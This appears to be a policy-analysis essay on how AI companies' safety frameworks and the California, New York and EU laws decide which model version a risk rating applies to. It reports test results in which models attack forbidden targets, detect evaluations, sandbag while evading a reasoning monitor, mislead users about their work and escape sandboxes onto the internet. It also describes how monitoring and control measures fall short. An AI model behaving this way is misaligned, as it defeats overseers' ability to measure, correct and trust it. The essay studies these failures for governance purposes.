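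The evidence about Astra's behavior is mixed. OpenAI built a test modeled on the Hugging Face break-in, with extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting target outside the permitted area. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI also had both models redo more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, using simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for Sol.

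The UK AI Security Institute got a worse result in its simulated hacking tests, where Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether it could use the internet. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use. The tests involved no real systems, and Astra often suspected this, so the institute was unsure how much the behavior would carry over to real work. Apollo Research, a safety organization, found that Astra seldom misbehaved in its tests but expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of them, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence either way.

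Monitoring is supposed to catch what training misses, but Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It writes down less of its reasoning and is much better at controlling what the written part reveals. When OpenAI instructed it to secretly sabotage simulated company systems, it sometimes avoided triggering the highest-level alert. OpenAI also told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so deliberately. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

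That last result also matters for Astra's other ratings. Sandbagging can't produce a high hacking score, so it doesn't cast doubt on the Critical rating. But it could have lowered the scores behind OpenAI's findings that Astra was below Critical for biology and below High for AI self-improvement. There was no sign that this had happened, and OpenAI had to instruct the model to underperform to get the effect.

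### Whether "Critical" forbids release

Many readers of the first Preparedness Framework understood its risk levels as limits. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, says the 2023 framework "limits model deployment or development based on risk levels". Mowshowitz thought at the time that a model should never reach the critical level, even in training. On that view, OpenAI should have stopped training Astra before it reached that level.

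OpenAI's own wording was more permissive in both versions. The table shows how each version applies to Astra, assuming Astra would also have counted as Critical in 2023, since the thresholds largely date from then.

| Decision | 2023 wording | 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Allowed if the protected product scores medium or lower | Allowed if OpenAI's leadership judges the safeguards sufficient |
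| Release to approved defenders | Allowed if vetting users counts as lowering the score to medium | Allowed on the same kind of judgment |
| Further training | Allowed if mitigations lower the score to high | Forbidden until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have tested Astra again with its protections on. With those protections, Astra completes 2.4% of requests for working exploits, so it would very likely have scored medium or lower, and OpenAI could have released it to the public. If the note in *Path to Astra* is accurate, the Daybreak Blue version scored 100% on ExploitBench, and testing it again would not lower its score to medium. OpenAI could have released that version only by counting the vetting of users as a mitigation, which the 2023 framework suggested it could do.

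The same difficulty would have been greater during training, because a model may not have learned to refuse anything yet. At that stage, the outside world's protection comes mostly from isolation and monitoring, which a hacking test can't measure. OpenAI would have had to rely on judgment to decide that a well-guarded Critical model counted as High.

Under the 2025 rules, Astra is Critical in every configuration, because safeguards no longer change the rating. OpenAI can still release a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its leadership decided that Astra's did. Both versions of the rules therefore permit the public release, and the complaint that OpenAI broke an outright ban on releasing Critical models is wrong.

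It's less clear whether OpenAI followed the rule on training. For a Critical model, the 2025 text requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI stopped the work that didn't meet its new controls and let some Astra training continue under them. It could argue that the model was only suspected of being Critical until September 1, or that the new controls were the safeguards the text required. OpenAI had declared its safeguards sufficient by the time it confirmed the rating, so Astra was never officially Critical without safeguards that the company considered adequate.

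That order of events is convenient for OpenAI, though not necessarily cynical. OpenAI acted on the suspicion more than three weeks before confirming the rating, which is better than waiting for certainty. But it hasn't published a standard that an outsider could use to check the result. *Path to Astra* comes closest by requiring safeguards to "robustly prevent" misuse for serious attacks and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. These requirements describe goals without specifying how many attacks may get through or how quickly a monitor has to react.

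### The objection that OpenAI judged its own case

Stein-Perlman had pointed to this gap in April 2025. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that the framework wasn't "much of a commitment" and that its proposed safeguards against misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) were inadequate.

OpenAI decided both that Astra was Critical and that its protections were sufficient. It had little reason to exaggerate the Critical finding, which made the launch slower and more expensive. The finding that the protections were sufficient allowed the launch, and it rests on weaker evidence. The public can read only a summary of the internal Safeguards Report that supports it.

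OpenAI answers that the full report contains details that would help attackers, and that outsiders tested both halves of its case. Irregular examined Astra's hacking ability, the four private firms attacked its safeguards, and the UK institute and Apollo studied its behavior. A committee of OpenAI's board also oversees the leadership's decisions. These are real checks, and the system card includes several results unfavorable to the company. But each outside tester examined only one part, some in just a few days, and none appears to have been asked whether the safeguards as a whole were sufficient. An independent reviewer with access to the full report could answer that question without publishing details that would help attackers.

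Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, as Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describes. The newer model had misled users more often about what it had done, and had gone ahead with tasks without asking for permission. The cancellation is good evidence that safety staff can stop a launch. But OpenAI canceled the model because of how it behaved in tests, not because of a capability rating, so the decision doesn't clarify what a Critical rating forbids.

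### Why the rating applies before release

A model's weapons knowledge does little harm until someone uses the model, but a model that can break into computers on its own might also break out of the guarded server it runs on. The 2025 framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the systems a Critical model might attack. It also warns that even a High model, if it could act on its own for long periods, might get past the sandboxes and monitors OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

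The Hugging Face break-in is an example, and the version of the models involved matters a great deal. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed that several models were "operating under reduced safeguards" in an internal hacking evaluation when they got onto the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. "Reduced safeguards" could refer to refusal training, outside filters or both. Refusals had presumably been reduced, since a model that refuses to hack would not show how well it can hack. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had on its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

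If that is right, the break-in depended on the version of the models, because the production safeguards would have stopped it. With those safeguards, the same models would not have violated a rule about released products. The rule also wouldn't have applied, because OpenAI said that none of the models involved was planned for an upcoming release.

This result complicates the practice, common to OpenAI and Anthropic, of testing models with their refusals and filters removed. In biology tests, this produces alarming text, but in hacking tests, the company creates the most dangerous version of the model it will ever have and instructs it to attack computer systems. The tests are still necessary, but because testers don't know the model's score until afterwards, the isolation has to be strong enough for the highest score it might get.

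Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the models staff used day to day and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The 2025 framework had a similar gap. For a model rated High for hacking, it required safeguards against misaligned behavior before "large-scale internal deployment", and it's doubtful that an evaluation counts as deployment at all.

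Under much broader rules introduced in August, OpenAI now monitors all training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it also monitors every other use with tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Astra also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely for coding.

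The new controls didn't prevent another escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, reports that a research model still in training got limited internet access on September 20 through a gap in OpenAI's network isolation. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Astra was already on sale by then, so the strictest precautions applied to models the public couldn't use.

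### The framework that was supposed to follow

OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3 of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI still used the label "Critical" when it rated GPT-6 Cyber in November. In May, when it published a separate framework on legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

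The nearest thing to a replacement is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November 18. It divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on a model's alignment, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once staff or customers have the model, its alignment and the controls around it matter more.

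According to the post, OpenAI asks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to, so no single version of the model is the one that counts. For Astra, that would mean separate answers for the model in a training cluster, the coding agent used by OpenAI's staff and the product in ChatGPT. This approach fits the facts of 2026 much better than a rule that starts at release, and it would have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face.

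The three-stage review could also make the Critical rating less important. Under the 2025 framework, the rating at least triggers a written instruction to halt development until the safeguards are specified. In the three-stage review, OpenAI judges whether protections are "sufficient" three times instead of once, and under the post's wording the Safety Advisory Group "may" review those judgments but doesn't have to. If version 3 keeps the three stages, OpenAI will need to specify what safeguards a Critical model must have at each one, including during the tests that establish whether it's Critical.

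## Claude Mythos 5.2 and the stronger models kept inside Anthropic

A model that speeds up AI research does so mainly for the company that built it, often before release, so a rule that covers only public products applies too late. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said the model had not reached the company's red line for automated research. By then Anthropic had finished training a newer, unreleased model, and critics argued that the company was at or past the line.

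The public safeguards have little bearing on this dispute. Like the earlier pairs, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Limits on hacking and biology wouldn't stop an Anthropic engineer from using that model to make its successor train faster.

### The threshold for automated research

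Anthropic gives AI research its own threshold partly because faster progress there could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition means that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which overall capabilities improve, and that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

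Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year, for a 9-fold increase overall. A year at double the rate would bring an increase of about 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

The acceleration condition was easier to meet in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, than in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

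| | Version 3.1 (April) | Version 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress must be at least double | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help |
| "Extended" means | Not applicable | At least three model generations |
| If the trend continues, it | "could lead" to even greater acceleration | "seems likely to lead" to it |

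In the July changelog, Anthropic says people had asked whether the threshold would be met if progress were steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Suppose capabilities have been rising by 10 points a year on an index. Once the easy ideas run out, human researchers alone would manage only 5 points a year, but with AI they keep the pace at 10. This doubling meets that part of the condition under the April wording, but under the July wording the pace would also have to reach 20.

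Anthropic's reason for the change is that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and the threshold is meant to identify the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose. But half of a company's progress in this situation would come from AI, which is a lot of dependence for a threshold on automated research to leave out. The policy's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings might cover some of the danger.

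The three-generation requirement, by contrast, prevents one exceptional model from setting the threshold too high. If Anthropic could use as its baseline a single model that had improved at a rate of 30 points a year through human effort alone, the threshold would be 60 points a year.

Only the condition about replacing staff describes an ability that someone could test in a checkpoint. The acceleration condition is about the pace of the whole company, which depends on the models its staff use, whether or not it sells those models.

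### When a Risk Report must cover an internal model

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model. They must also cover an internally deployed model if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or high-stakes misalignment than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

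Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has already analyzed publicly. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination. For example, if staff start using a model on August 1 and Anthropic makes the determination on September 15, the analysis is due by October 15, about eleven weeks after staff started using the model.

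The minimum rule probably covers little of what happened in 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. A model could therefore do much of the company's research without triggering automatic coverage.

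Outside review has also lagged behind Anthropic's models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR published it in May, a month after Anthropic had given partners the stronger Mythos Preview. METR later compared Anthropic's August report with private data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

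Anthropic does not have to stop just because a model crosses the research threshold. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete copy and publish comments. Anthropic also plans ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of critical development work. It commits to delays only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model but can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

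Anthropic recommends that all developers at this threshold show that even malicious insiders with full access couldn't use AI to cause a catastrophe. The version to protect here is therefore the one employees use, and Anthropic says the argument has to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. It also says the controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

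### Which models METR's figures describe

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. Much of the data concerned three unreleased models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October.

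Mowshowitz uses the system card to identify Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. Before the release, METR tested an early version that was "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Model 4 is presumably the unnamed internal model whose score also appears in the system card.

| Figure | What it measures | Models it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's estimate of growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | Anthropic's successive models, including unreleased ones |
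| About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | METR's overall judgment of progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Anthropic's models as a group |
| 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) | A similar estimate, apparently Anthropic's own | Anthropic's successive models |
| About 12 times | Staff members' estimates of their own productivity | The most capable internal model |
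| A "substantial step above Fable 5.1" | METR's tests on tasks with checkable answers | The early version of Model 3 |

The 1.9 figure compares the slopes of two trend lines, and a slope needs several models, so Mowshowitz is only partly right that it refers to Model 4. The benchmark scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once without a lasting change of pace.

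The 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress, so it also isn't an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but said other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Suppose the old pace was 10 points a year and the new one is 19. If AI accounts for more than half of the extra 9 points, Anthropic's pace without AI would be between 10 and 14.5 points a year. AI would then multiply progress by between 1.3 (19 ÷ 14.5) and 1.9 (19 ÷ 10). On these numbers, Anthropic falls short of a doubling under both the April and July wordings, so the extra baseline didn't change the result.

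The change from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" may matter more. METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress over the next 12 months, and described a "significant risk" that the acceleration would increase. This assessment satisfies "could" but less clearly satisfies "seems likely", especially since METR said it might be missing important bottlenecks.

### Whether Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold

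Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below its threshold for new biological weapons, but objects to the finding on automated research. He argues that the estimate of 1.88 is too close to 2. In 100 refits of the trend, 32 gave a result of 2 or higher, so Anthropic can't confidently rule out that internal use of the model doubles its rate of progress. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and said after reading her colleagues' report that it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the acceleration threshold.

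The obvious defense is the policy's distinction between productivity and progress. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, four for staff to write code and analyze results and six for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff twice as productive, the project takes eight weeks and research goes 1.25 times as fast. If it makes them 12 times as productive, the project takes about 6.3 weeks and research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Higher staff productivity alone can't shorten the project to less than six weeks, though AI could also find ways to need fewer experiments.

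So neither the 12-fold productivity that staff reported nor the growth in code output shows that Anthropic crossed the line. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were each adding over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July, METR (2026) likewise found that a more than twofold gain for researchers was compatible with Anthropic's statement that its overall research speedup was "well short of" twofold.

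The distinction doesn't answer Mowshowitz, however, because the 1.88 already measures progress. It comes from the models' scores, after whatever delays the experiments caused.

A better defense is that the threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. The lower standard, "plausible", applies only to whether automation is a substantial cause. With a best estimate just below 2, Anthropic could reasonably say that it hadn't observed a doubling. Under its 2025 policy, which required it to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, a one-in-three chance would almost certainly have counted as crossing it.

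Mowshowitz's claim that Anthropic must treat Mythos 5.2 as past the line is therefore stronger than the current text supports. But Anthropic did not apply the same caution to Mythos 5.2 and automated research that it had applied in June to Mythos 5 and known chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic also had good evidence on the other condition. METR thought the early version of Model 3 probably could not fully automate the company's AI research. That version was better at AI research than Mythos 5.2, so the finding should hold for the released model too. METR's interviews suggested that AI was speeding up research mostly by assisting people rather than working alone.

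The trend can't show how much Mythos 5.2 itself contributes, because the models that had raised Anthropic's scores by October were built with the help of earlier models. Anthropic made this point about Mythos Preview in April, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. It said human research accounted for the gains it could identify, and that the AI models available during the work were from a less capable generation. Mowshowitz replied that any boost from Mythos Preview would show up only months later. Because of the same lag, 1.88 could understate the effect of the models Anthropic's staff were using in November.

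Mowshowitz also finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately made Mythos 5.2 worse at AI research to keep it below the threshold. His only evidence is that the early version was stronger, which could have other explanations. Weakening the released model wouldn't slow Anthropic's own work, since its researchers could keep using the early version or Model 4. It would keep Anthropic below the threshold only if the company judged the released model alone, which is a good reason to judge the internal models too.

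### Anthropic's filing on future models

Anthropic soon gave a different answer for the company than for the model. Infobae reported that on November 2 Anthropic had updated the prospectus for its stock market listing to say that it might "imminently" meet the acceleration threshold, based on future models and not current ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic updated the filing again the day after it released Mythos 5.2, to say that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

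Anthropic judged that using Mythos 5.2 had not doubled its progress, but it also expected a doubling. These findings are compatible, and because the policy's wording is "observe or expect", the second is enough to meet the threshold. Mowshowitz was right about the company's position, even if the evidence on Mythos 5.2 was more evenly balanced than he acknowledged. Someone who read only the system card's conclusion about that model could easily have thought that Anthropic was still below its own threshold.

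It's less clear what the admission requires Anthropic to do. Outside review is mandatory when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one it concludes has crossed the research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold because of models it expects to build, there may not yet be a model that fits the definition. On a literal reading, Anthropic could be past its red line without having to get an outside review, though the policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review at any time.

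Such a review would be useful because the public can't check most of METR's work. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Indian Express reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speedup would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold the causes from competitors, but a reviewer bound by confidentiality could still see them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had some internal disagreements about its conclusions. McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, promised a separate report on where the company stands under the policy.

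Anthropic was also considering another change to the policy, to keep humans in charge of developing its most advanced models. It told investors that it did not expect it could safely let Claude design and build successive generations without meaningful human oversight or understanding. For now, the scaling policy is the main place where Anthropic makes commitments about internal models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

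## How California, New York and the European Union define the model being judged

Since the start of 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state can now sue a company that misapplies its own red line, whereas before the company risked mainly bad publicity. The outcome of a suit could depend on which version of a model the company's rule refers to. New York and the European Union have related texts, and a bill in the US Congress would go much further.

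| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Models above a limit on training compute, including those used only internally |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same models as SB 53 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act | All versions of a model that contribute to its risk |
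| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill, not a law | Systems with listed dangerous traits, even inside the company |

### Training compute and internal use in California

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies later. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

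Suppose a company pretrains a network with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The finished model, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, is a frontier model, but the pretrained checkpoint is not. If the company lightly fine-tunes that checkpoint to make a helpful-only version, that version is not a frontier model either on a literal reading, although it might be the most dangerous version the company has. Whether the law covers a model doesn't depend on what the model can do, and adding a classifier can't take it out of scope.

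The law is less clear about someone who retrains another company's open-weight model. The retrained copy seems to be a frontier model, since its total computing power includes the original training. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model, so someone who adds a day of fine-tuning probably has no duties under the law.

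To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This definition covers a public chatbot, a less restricted version for vetted customers, and downloadable weights. It excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a company can send a helpful-only version to an outside tester without deploying it.

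Most of SB 53's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must describe how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they assess models against those thresholds, and how they apply mitigations based on the results. That order suggests testing the model before mitigations are applied, but SB 53 doesn't require this. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The framework must explain how the company determines that a modification is substantial, so the company largely decides whether loosening a classifier counts.

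The definition of catastrophic risk also affects which safeguards matter. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For weapons, a model need only give someone expert-level help, but for hacking, it must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that writes exploits for a criminal who directs each step therefore doesn't seem to qualify, although blocking that kind of help is a major purpose of hacking classifiers.

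Developers can disregard information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model. This is stricter than Google's and Moonshot's marginal-risk arguments, because a developer can't disregard a dangerous answer just because a rival's model also gives it.

SB 53 also covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't limit the capabilities of internal models, so a company can comply with the law even if its framework contains no binding restriction on internal deployment.

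Some internal failures also fall outside the reporting rules. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Even if nobody is hurt, it must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking, not of deception, so that exception might not apply. But the duty to report deception would apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI.

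### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute over SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI also treated it as High for biology, but not for AI self-improvement (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used classifiers to send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was also withholding full access from developers who might automate the model at scale and offering vetted security professionals a trusted-access program.

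The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that a different set of safeguards was missing: those meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The 2025 Preparedness Framework required these safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for hacking, so OpenAI would have needed them for wide use by its own staff even if it had never sold the model. Filters on customers' requests can't meet this requirement.

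The Midas Project read the High rating as enough to trigger the requirement, but OpenAI read the clause as having a second condition. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in its safety report that the safeguards were necessary only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

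| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High for hacking | High for hacking, plus long-range autonomy |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Meets the condition | Meets only half of it |
| Result | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI complied |

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. The framework warns that a High model able to act alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's monitoring, which supports the company's account of what it meant. But that warning only explains the reason for the rule. The clause itself doesn't include the second condition, which OpenAI could easily have added, so the Midas Project seems to have the better argument on the wording.

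OpenAI's reading also makes the requirement depend on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no definitive test for. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the requirement did include this second condition, the evidence that the model didn't meet it was fairly weak.

Before 2026, this would have been an argument about how to read a company's policy. Under SB 53, it raises at least two legal questions: whether OpenAI complied with its framework, and whether its statements about compliance were materially false or misleading. The law excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it doesn't excuse noncompliance on the same grounds. OpenAI could therefore have broken the law even if it sincerely believed its own reading.

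A third question is whether the autonomy condition, if it was new, was a "material modification" to OpenAI's framework. A developer that makes such a modification has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the term. OpenAI presented its explanation as a clarification of what it had always meant.

No ruling or penalty over the complaint appears to have become public by early December. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It is still unsettled how much weight a company's later explanation of its own framework should carry.

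### Separate frameworks for legal compliance

Companies that must keep their published promises have a reason to make fewer precise ones. It's easier to show that a developer launched without a listed safeguard than that it failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called SB 53 a low floor because a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed.

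In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match legal requirements in California and Europe. It doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The new document covers hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It includes manipulation even though OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

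Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which contains its two tiers for hacking ability. If such a document is the one that counts under SB 53, a promise made only in the company's main safety policy may be harder to enforce. A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could then begin with whether the relevant clause was in the right document. Misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk would be illegal either way.

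### New York's near copy

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, although she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that on March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that align the act with California's law.

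The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The final version follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. Developers will have to publish a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

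One difference from California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), is that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write rules as well as enforce the law. The department could use that power to specify whether changing a model's classifiers creates a substantially modified version, a question California leaves mostly to developers.

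### The European code's answer to the problem of versions

The safety chapter of the EU's code is for companies with the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission describes these as the few providers with extra duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. Under the Act's original timetable, those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission could fine companies from August 2026. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company has met its duties.

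The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with versions more directly than either state law. One model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or mitigations. For assessing risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, widely used versions, and counterparts of the most advanced ones with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". A company that tested only its product would therefore not be following the code.

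Companies write their own red lines, which the code calls systemic risk tiers. They must make the tiers measurable and base them on capabilities, though they can also factor in a model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. Each risk that uses tiers must have at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, so its scale alone would no longer meet this requirement for GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability.

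A company may still release a model that reaches a tier if it decides the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests, later gains in ability, and mitigations that attackers get around. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must fix the problem before it continues to develop, sell or use the model. This is a real prohibition, but the company itself writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk.

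The tests have to cover a model both with and without its mitigations. Testers need adequate access to the version with the fewest mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They must be at least as skilled at eliciting dangerous abilities as likely attackers would be, and must check whether refusals have artificially lowered the scores. They also have to test the mitigations against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and test them more thoroughly the more the company's safety argument relies on them.

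The company reports the results to the EU's AI Office, including a comparison of the risk with mitigations in place and the risk with the model "fully elicited". This is close to the two measurements that Bowen and colleagues asked companies to publish, but the public gets only a summary, and only when it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

A company can skip outside testing before release if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must have no known difference in its safety mitigations that could materially raise the risk. The comparison is between single versions, even when they share the same weights. Two such versions would get the same scores with their filters off, but one sold without hacking classifiers would fail the mitigations condition if the assessed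 version had them.

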